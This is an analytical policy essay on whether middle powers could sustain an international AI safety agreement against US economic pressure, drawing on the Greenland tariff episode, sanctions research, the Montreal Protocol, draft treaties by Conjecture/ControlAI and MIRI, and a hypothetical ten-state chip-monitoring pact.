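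Whether any of this changed Trump's mind is uncertain. CSIS's *Why Economic Coercion Over Greenland Would Backfire* notes that observers attributed the retreat to financial markets, since American share prices fell 2 percent in a day and the government's borrowing costs reached a five-month high. Trump also said he and NATO's secretary-general had agreed on the framework of a deal. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen conceded that other factors may have contributed but insisted they wouldn't have worked without European firmness and unity. Bruegel's *What can Europe learn from Trump's Greenland tariff threats?* (2026) also credits the mix of mild public language and clear readiness to retaliate.

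The market explanation and the deterrence explanation partly overlap, because investors who sell shares at the prospect of a trade war assume that the other side will retaliate. But market turmoil can put pressure on Washington even when Europe does little. CSIS reports that turmoil in the bond market contributed to the administration's decision to pause its worldwide tariffs in April 2025.

The episode is therefore weak evidence that joint counter-threats deter. At most, it shows that the EU can prepare to retaliate when a member's territory is at stake. AI inspections would stir much weaker feelings, and Germany would have more reason to hesitate. The deterrence may also have been temporary, since Chatham House's *Trump's Davos speech backed off escalation in Greenland* (2026) stresses that Trump ruled out the tariffs only "for now".

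### Backing by an international organisation

If members of an AI agreement punish an American company for refusing inspection, Washington may answer with sanctions of its own. In *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, Mertens studied the closely related question of whether countries that impose sanctions suffer less retaliation when an international organisation supports them. Such support could reduce retaliation because other members might join in if the target escalates, and because the organisation's approval makes retaliation harder to justify.

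Mertens used the TIES data, counted each sanctioning country separately, and defined retaliation as any sanctions the target imposed on that country within 365 days. In the main analysis, Mertens also modelled which threats governments carried out, because weak countries may back down when they expect retaliation.

On average, an organisation's backing lowered the predicted chance of retaliation by 3.8 percentage points. Countries weaker than their target got nearly all of the benefit. Without backing, the predicted chance was 1 percent for a country with more than a hundred times its target's economic output and 12.2 percent for one with less than a third of it. With backing, the chances were 1.3 and 1.7 percent.

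In one of Mertens's examples, the WTO authorised Canada and Mexico in 2015 to impose more than $1 billion in trade sanctions over American meat-labelling rules. The United States didn't retaliate, and its officials argued at home that the country had to drop the rules to comply with its WTO obligations.

Organisations may prefer to support sanctions that are unlikely to provoke retaliation, which would exaggerate the effect. Mertens tried to correct for this with a model that predicts support and retaliation together, and the result held. In a further test that compared the same pairs of countries over time, the extra benefit for weak countries remained, but the general benefit was no longer statistically significant in the full model. Retaliation is also rare, with only 73 instances in the main sample.

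The result may not apply to the United States today. The data end in 2005, and since 2019 the United States has blocked the WTO's appeals body, without which the WTO can't reliably authorise sanctions. The US government has also put sanctions on the ICC. An organisation's approval offers little protection from a government that objects to the organisation itself.

Broad membership may protect an AI agreement more than outside approval does. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea together have an economy about as large as that of the United States, and in Mertens's results a coalition of that size faces a fairly low risk of retaliation even without outside approval. Such approval would help a group of small countries much more, but they would have to find an organisation in which neither great power can block a decision, and the negotiations would take time.

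### Exemptions for the strongest objector

Members can also give the objector part of what it wants. Mertens (2022), an earlier version of Mertens's work, found that targets retaliate less when they are offered some benefit for cooperating, though mostly rich countries can afford to offer one. An exemption costs nothing up front, but it makes the agreement less effective, especially if the exempted country causes much of the problem.

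The Montreal Protocol allowed exceptions that did little to weaken it. Developing members got ten extra years to meet each target, but only if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year. The negotiators reasoned that such countries used too little to do much additional damage. Members could also keep using small amounts for essential purposes, such as some medical products, and they reviewed those exceptions regularly.

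An AI agreement that exempted American developers would resemble an ozone treaty that exempted DuPont. Some partial exemptions would weaken the agreement less. Members could accept American safety tests in place of their own if the developer shared the results, as the Montreal Protocol accepted non-members that met its limits. They could also exclude military systems, which the great powers would never open to inspection, or give foreign companies two more years to comply, after which the great power would have to ask again for more time. These exemptions could satisfy a government that dislikes foreign inspectors, but not one that rejects the limits themselves.

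### Monitoring that the coercer can't switch off

An inspectorate that runs on American cloud services, checks American chips with American software and pays its staff through banks that need dollars would depend on Washington's goodwill for its daily work. The ICC has already encountered this risk. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that its chief prosecutor, who was under American sanctions, had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. That October the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

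An AI inspectorate could get much of its information without the great powers' help. Customs officers in member countries record imported chips, electricity companies know which buildings use as much power as a town, and European and Japanese satellites can photograph construction sites. Chips that report their own location would be cheaper to track, but this would rely on the companies that design them, most of which are American.

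States can build an independent monitoring network, as they did for the nuclear test ban. The organisation that monitors the ban has more than 300 facilities around the world and detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, although the treaty isn't in force. But the United States is its largest contributor, so the network is independent only in a technical sense.

An inspectorate could avoid relying on American services fairly cheaply, because it needs only a few servers, a bank and some insurance. Members could hold its money at one of their central banks and insure its staff themselves. Washington could then cut off staff salaries only by threatening an ally's central bank. Staff who travel to the United States or keep savings there would still be exposed to American retaliation, as would European suppliers with American customers.

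Testing the models independently is much harder. Inspectors can run Chinese open-weight models on their own machines, but they can examine an unreleased American model only if its developer lets them. Without that access, inspectors under a monitoring agreement could still learn where the computing power is and roughly how much of it a company has, but not what the company's best model can do.

### Features that work against each other

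Becoming more independent of the United States can weaken middle powers' counter-threats. Japan can threaten to withhold chemicals from American chip suppliers only while those companies still buy from Japan. If middle powers build their own payment systems and chips, the United States will have a reason to build its own chemical plants, and both sides will lose leverage. Clayton and colleagues found that a small amount of diversification gives a lot of protection, which suggests that members could limit this problem by securing a second source for only the few things they can't do without and continuing to trade in everything else.

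Exemptions weaken trade limits in a similar way. If members exempt American companies and then restrict trade with a small country for hosting the same kind of data centre, that country has a fair complaint, and others will probably sympathise.

A long lock-in is also hard to combine with rules that keep up with AI. A government might accept three years without an exit if it knew what the rules would be, but a compute threshold could need changing every year. The Montreal Protocol lets its members tighten existing limits by majority vote, and the change binds all of them six months later without new ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the members that ratify it. According to the OECD report, members have always tightened the limits by consensus and have never used the majority vote. An AI agreement could copy this division by allowing quick changes to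 numerical limits and requiring a slower amendment process for changes to what inspectors may look at. But a consensus rule, even an informal one, would let a great power block every update by winning over a single member.

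## How the proposed AI agreements would stand up to pressure

Several groups have drafted agreements to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and two of the drafts differ on who would lead. Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, want middle powers to begin without the United States or China and then press both to join. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, wants the two great powers to lead. No government has adopted either draft, and what the planners expect may differ a good deal from what governments would do.

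### Starting without the superpowers

The Conjecture and ControlAI proposal would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. The planners wanted the group to be large enough to put pressure on a superpower, and they wanted members to avoid provoking one or sacrificing much before the group reached that size.

The EU and Japan together would meet the economic requirement, but the population requirement is much harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, Norway and Brazil have only about 12 percent of the world's people. To reach 20 percent, they would need India, or roughly the populations of Indonesia, Nigeria and Mexico combined. A great power that wanted to stop the agreement could therefore concentrate on India. It might find India hard to push. In a passage Drezner quotes in *The Middle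 Power Dilemma?*, the political scientist Michael Beckley concedes that a few large middle powers may keep more freedom than most. But India voted to delay the shipping carbon price, and it may not be interested in joining.

Once the agreement was in force, members would stop or restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of AI services from them. Unlike the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, these would hurt the members first. Japanese companies that use American models could lose access to some of them on the first day, before Washington retaliated.

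Members would also agree on a list of dangerous AI research and attach a joint penalty to each item. As an outside country went further with this research, they would tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally cut it off from their economies. They would act together to make the penalties predictable and to spread any retaliation across the group. The second effect is doubtful, because members can coordinate their own penalties but can't make the United States spread its retaliation evenly.

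As a last step, members would claim a right of self-defence. They would treat the most dangerous AI development as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which could justify force in extreme cases. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and governments disagree about how far this covers attacks that haven't happened yet. Few would accept that a training run in Texas qualifies. The clause would also make the agreement more dangerous to join, because Washington could present it as a hostile military pact, and most of the likely members depend on the United States for their defence.

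A companion paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, helps explain why the planners would go so far. According to the paper, middle powers have little chance of winning a race to superintelligence and little ability to stop the superpowers on their own. They could still ally with one superpower and hope it wins, a strategy the paper calls "Vassal's Wager", but this fails if the superpower loses control of its AI or the race leads to a major war. Governments have little reason to sign unless they accept this analysis, and those that do may see confrontation as the less dangerous choice.

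### Picking off members one at a time

In an online discussion of the proposal, a reader objected that even if members plan to absorb retaliation together, Washington can press them separately and make early defection attractive. One of the planners agreed this was a good point and said there hadn't been time to address it in the first version. The planner suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. Governments would also need to be deeply convinced that superintelligence is dangerous, because weaker motives could easily give way under pressure.

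In the exit model, heavier penalties for leaving keep a state in the agreement under greater pressure. The state in the earlier example left once the chance of being punished for staying passed 0.3. If the penalty for leaving rises from 1 to 4, it stays until that chance passes 0.6.

The members might not be able to impose such a penalty, though. Canada sends only about a tenth of its goods exports to Britain, Germany, France, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Australia combined, so these countries can't threaten it with anything close to what Washington can. They would also be punishing an ally for giving in to a threat they had failed to protect it from. And the penalty clause might deter a government that was unsure about the danger of AI from joining, which would make the population requirement even harder to meet.

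### An agreement led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft article by article. An Executive Council would run the agreement, and at first the United States and China would be its only members. If both agreed, they could amend it for everyone. Other parties could suggest changes, but the council wouldn't have to adopt them.

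The draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model warrants extra safety duties. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no approval.

Enforcing these limits depends on knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors in a site declared to the inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running efficiently, they would take about a week to reach the lower training limit and two years to reach the upper one, so smaller groups could stay outside the system at fairly low risk. Governments would have to update their chip registers at least every 90 days and get permission before moving chips.

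Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the declared computations to see whether the results matched. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so the chips would then be useful mainly for running models.

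Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Members would also monitor chip factories so that new chips were added to the register immediately.

A country that stayed out would struggle to buy AI chips or the machines to make them, because members would normally refuse to sell. MIRI also proposes import bans on non-members' AI services, and trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans if incentives fail. It notes that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on the United States, China or both for trade and technology. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters, and poorer ones would get technical help. As a last resort against a country trying to build superintelligence,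 members could sabotage its project or bomb its data centres.

In this design, coercion would push middle powers into the agreement and keep them there. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its larger groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. It could still be attacked afterwards if it pursued superintelligence. In the exit model, the penalty *s* would be very large, and leaving would increase the danger from the great powers.

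Middle powers would give up much of their independence in exchange for this security. The Netherlands, for example, would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing before ASML could sell a lithography machine, even to another member. It would hand control of its best bargaining tool to the two governments it might want to use it against.

The great powers would be much harder to hold to the rules. A surprise inspection would need the council's unanimous approval, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory, though the other could still use spies and satellites. The withdrawal rules might work against the Netherlands, but nobody could safely force either nuclear-armed power to surrender its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions didn't stop even North Korea, a weaker country, from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation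 Treaty.

The draft also assumes that the US and Chinese governments want an agreement. Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to halt AI development. The two have since discussed guardrails but have announced nothing close to joint inspections.

### Leicht's case against relying on middle powers

Policy researcher Anton Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that safety advocates should stop trying to use other countries to influence American and Chinese AI development. He praises the Conjecture and ControlAI paper for being honest about what such influence would take. But he says the plan has "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection", and thinks a politically mixed group of countries would never accept it. He concedes that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage but says using it would be "economically suicidal".

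He expects ordinary regulation to face similar trouble. If a European rule becomes a real burden, an American developer can ask Washington to intervene. He also thinks the campaign hurts its own cause. In middle powers, safety advocates look willing to sacrifice the national interest for a global mission, while in the United States they seem to be bypassing voters.

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht compares AI with the naval arms race after the First World War. Good arguments and high costs didn't stop that race. The Washington Naval Treaty came in 1922, when Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need for more ships. On this view, middle powers can't bring about a treaty until the great powers' own incentives change. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) recommend that middle powers focus on adopting frontier AI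 well in their governments and economies.

Leicht's criticism of the Conjecture and ControlAI plan is hard to answer. Members would have to give up American technology, threaten their main protector and trust that no other member will accept a private offer. The fate of the shipping carbon price also supports his view that Washington will fight rules that apply to American companies. His prediction about the EU's AI Act remains open, because the AI Office received its enforcement powers after he wrote.

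The criticism applies less to agreements that don't try to control American development. Schwab and colleagues accept that middle powers acting individually can't write treaties that bind frontier developers, but think they can build the practical systems such treaties would need. A shared inspectorate already able to count chips would be useful if the United States and China later agreed on limits.

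His alternative also has a drawback that he doesn't fully address. If a health service runs on American models, a threat to withdraw them becomes more serious. Forethought, a research organisation, argues the opposite, that wider use makes it more expensive for AI companies to cut a country off. Both effects are real, but the country could have more to lose, because its hospital system might stop working, while the company would lose only one market.

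Some of Leicht's readers would instead use the chip supply chain to bargain for access to frontier models. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj proposes that allies pool their control over it. Forethought would also have them threaten to supply China if Washington refused access. These plans conflict with a safety agreement, because a government can't promise Washington a steady supply of chip-making equipment in return for access and also threaten to withhold it over inspections. Access to better models would also be an obvious bribe for a government thinking of leaving the agreement.

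### A hypothetical pact of ten states

A less ambitious agreement would give Washington less to attack. Suppose Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and South Korea agreed to register large groups of AI chips, report new data centres and admit inspectors from a small joint agency. They would set no limits on training and impose no obligations on non-member countries, although American and Chinese companies with data centres in member countries would have to comply. No government has proposed this pact, but it allows the earlier arguments to be tested with real countries.

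The ten produce about 23 percent of world output with less than 9 percent of the world's people. The table uses rounded trade figures for 2024, the last full year before the current round of American tariffs.

| Member | Goods sold to the US, % of its economy | Its share of US goods imports, % | Goods sold to China, % of its economy | Main contribution to AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 18 | 13 | 1 | Little |
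| South Korea | 7 | 4 | 7 | Most high-bandwidth memory |
| Japan | 4 | 5 | 3 | Wafers and light-sensitive chemicals |
| Germany | 3 | 5 | 2 | Optics and lasers for ASML |
| Netherlands | 3 | 1 | 2 | All extreme ultraviolet lithography machines |
| Britain | 2 | 2 | 1 | Arm's processor designs |
| France | 2 | 2 | 1 | Little |
| Brazil | 2 | 1 | 4 | Little |
| Norway | 1 | Under 1 | 1 | Little |
| Australia | 1 | Under 1 | 7 | Little |

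Canada would probably be the first to give in to American tariffs. Exports to the United States make up more than twice as large a share of Canada's economy as of South Korea's, and Canada quickly gave way over its digital services tax. But that concession didn't end the dispute, which gives Canada a reason to hold out. To pressure Canada with tariffs, the United States would also have to tax an eighth of its own imports, including much of its foreign oil.

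South Korea is the most likely to yield if Washington extends its threats to security or if Beijing also objects. It sells about as much to China as to the United States, and it relies on American troops to help deter North Korea. Its chip industry is even more exposed to Chinese pressure, since more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, according to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026). South Korea might stay in the pact but promise not to support stricter inspections, much as it offered assurances instead of reversing course in the missile-defence dispute.

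The pact could survive Canada's departure more easily than South Korea's. Canada makes few of the parts that go into AI chips, and a developer who wants to avoid inspectors can already build in the United States. The inspectorate could use the output of South Korea's memory factories to estimate how many AI chips the world is producing, because those chips need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory.

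At least one member would probably concede something. If each of the ten members had a one in four chance of giving way, and they decided independently, the chance that all would hold out would be about 6 percent. Governments watch each other, so the real chance could be quite different. Still, the pact should be able to keep working after losing a member. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties helps a little, since under it an agreement doesn't end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to start, unless its text says otherwise.

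### Selective and uniform pressure

Washington could punish one member or all ten. To compare these options, suppose a broad tariff costs a member a sixth of the value of its sales to the United States, after exporters redirect what they can to other buyers. The fraction is a guess, but it shows how losses would differ between members. Canada would lose about 3 percent of its annual output, South Korea a little over 1 percent, Japan 0.6 percent and Australia less than 0.2 percent.

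If the United States punished only Canada, Canada would lose about $69 billion a year. If all the members shared that loss in proportion to the size of their economies, each would pay about 0.3 percent of its output, which could in principle keep Canada in the agreement. But Germany would have to pay almost $13 billion a year to protect a system for counting chips, and nobody offered Lithuania help on anything like that scale.

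Punishing all ten members would mean tariffs on about a third of American goods imports. That would be expensive for American consumers, but nobody can rule it out, because the Trump administration announced worldwide tariffs in 2025. The members would together lose about 0.7 percent of their output.

In the earlier example, pooling did nothing against uniform pressure because every member lost the same amount. Here pooling would still help, because only Canada and South Korea would lose more than the average. The other eight would have to pay them while facing tariffs themselves. Australia's cost would rise from under 0.2 percent of its output to 0.7 percent, giving it a reason to leave the pool even if it was willing to stay in the pact.

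Selective pressure is therefore the better choice for Washington, at least with tariffs. Eight of the ten members would lose too little for a general tariff to be a strong threat, and including them would make the tariff much more expensive. Nagy, in *Why Defection Undermines Coalition Against U.S. Economic Pressure*, reaches a similar conclusion about Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada, which failed to act together to resist American tariff threats. He models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by defecting whatever the others do, and calls joint resistance a structural impossibility. That is too strong, because defecting stops being the better choice if the others cover most of the loss or if Washington is likely to return with new demands.

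Withholding chips would also work better against individual members than against all ten at once. All ten depend on American-designed AI processors. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them. If Washington cut off all ten members, it would threaten its own industry's suppliers, including ASML and two of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) names Japan's Shin-Etsu and SUMCO as major suppliers of silicon wafers. If Washington cut off only Brazil or Norway, it would put none of these supplies at risk unless the other members had promised to respond.

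A chip cut-off would harm Brazil gradually. Its data centres would keep running with the processors they had, but AI chips last only a few years, and Brazilian companies would fall behind competitors that could buy new ones. The other members would have some time to find a solution, perhaps by renting computing power in their own data centres to Brazil, if the American licence terms allowed it.

### How much conviction would help

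The planner also answered the bilateral-pressure objection by saying that governments must be deeply convinced of the danger. In the exit model, conviction raises *v*, the value a state loses by its own exit. As a rough calculation, suppose a government values avoiding a global catastrophe at a hundred years of national output. If it thinks its own membership lowers the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, membership is worth 10 percent of a year's output. Even Canada should then accept a guaranteed loss of 3 percent of output for a year to stay in.

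The result depends heavily on how much one member's participation lowers the risk. If it lowers the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point, membership is worth only 0.1 percent of a year's output, and Canada should leave once the chance of punishment passes about 1 in 30. A prime minister can be terrified of superintelligence and still doubt that inspecting Canadian data centres will prevent it, because the most dangerous models are being trained in the United States and China. The government therefore has to believe not only in the danger but also that the agreement will work and that Canada's membership matters.

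There is some evidence that governments resist pressure harder when they think much is at stake. Lawfare reports that NATO allies stayed united against the United States during the Greenland crisis and publicly considered retaliation. The Pacific island states, some of which could lose much of their land to rising seas, mostly voted against delaying the shipping carbon price, although they had at first withheld their support because they wanted a stronger one. Governments that fear a catastrophe may be hard to intimidate, but they may also want stronger measures, so a modest monitoring pact might not appeal to them.

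Fear could also push a government towards a great power. A government that thinks only Washington can prevent a disaster, or that it will need the best American models to defend itself, has more reason to avoid a quarrel with the United States.

Most governments are far from this level of concern. Chatham House finds that AI is still peripheral for decision-makers, and that middle powers have become less interested in strict rules because they worry about losing access to frontier technology. A serious accident might change this quickly. A government elected afterwards might be willing to risk American tariffs, but the pact would probably not exist yet, and members would have to negotiate it in a hurry.

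### If a great power expects to win

The planners at Conjecture and ControlAI concede that their economic penalties may fail if they come too late. A superpower that expects superintelligence soon, and expects it to bring lasting dominance, may accept very large losses for a chance at it. For example, if it expected to win within two years, it would care little about sanctions that take five years to do their damage.

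Such a government would not necessarily accept every loss. It might not mind measures that only made the country poorer, such as losing wine exports or even a percentage point of growth, but it would mind losing the memory chips for its next data centre, because that would slow down the project. Its leaders would also have to agree that they were about to win. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that neither superpower has settled on what winning means, because each is divided internally. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) considers the effect of superintelligence on international relations very hard to predict, which should make a cautious leader less willing to stake everything on superintelligence.

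A more awkward problem for middle powers is that they could slow the United States more than China. Export controls already deny China much of their best chipmaking equipment and memory chips, so if the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea withheld their products from everyone, American developers would lose the most. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if American developers paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Washington would therefore see a cut-off as help for Beijing and would probably fight it as hard as it could. Japan and South Korea also fear China, so they would be reluctant to try it.

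The ten-state pact doesn't run this risk, because it wouldn't slow anyone down. A great power close to superintelligence would have little reason to punish the pact's members, unless some of the crucial chips were in a member's territory. For the same reason, the pact couldn't stop that power from going ahead. Members could detect large projects within their own borders and warn other governments, but they would have to rely on satellites and intelligence to find those in the United States and China.
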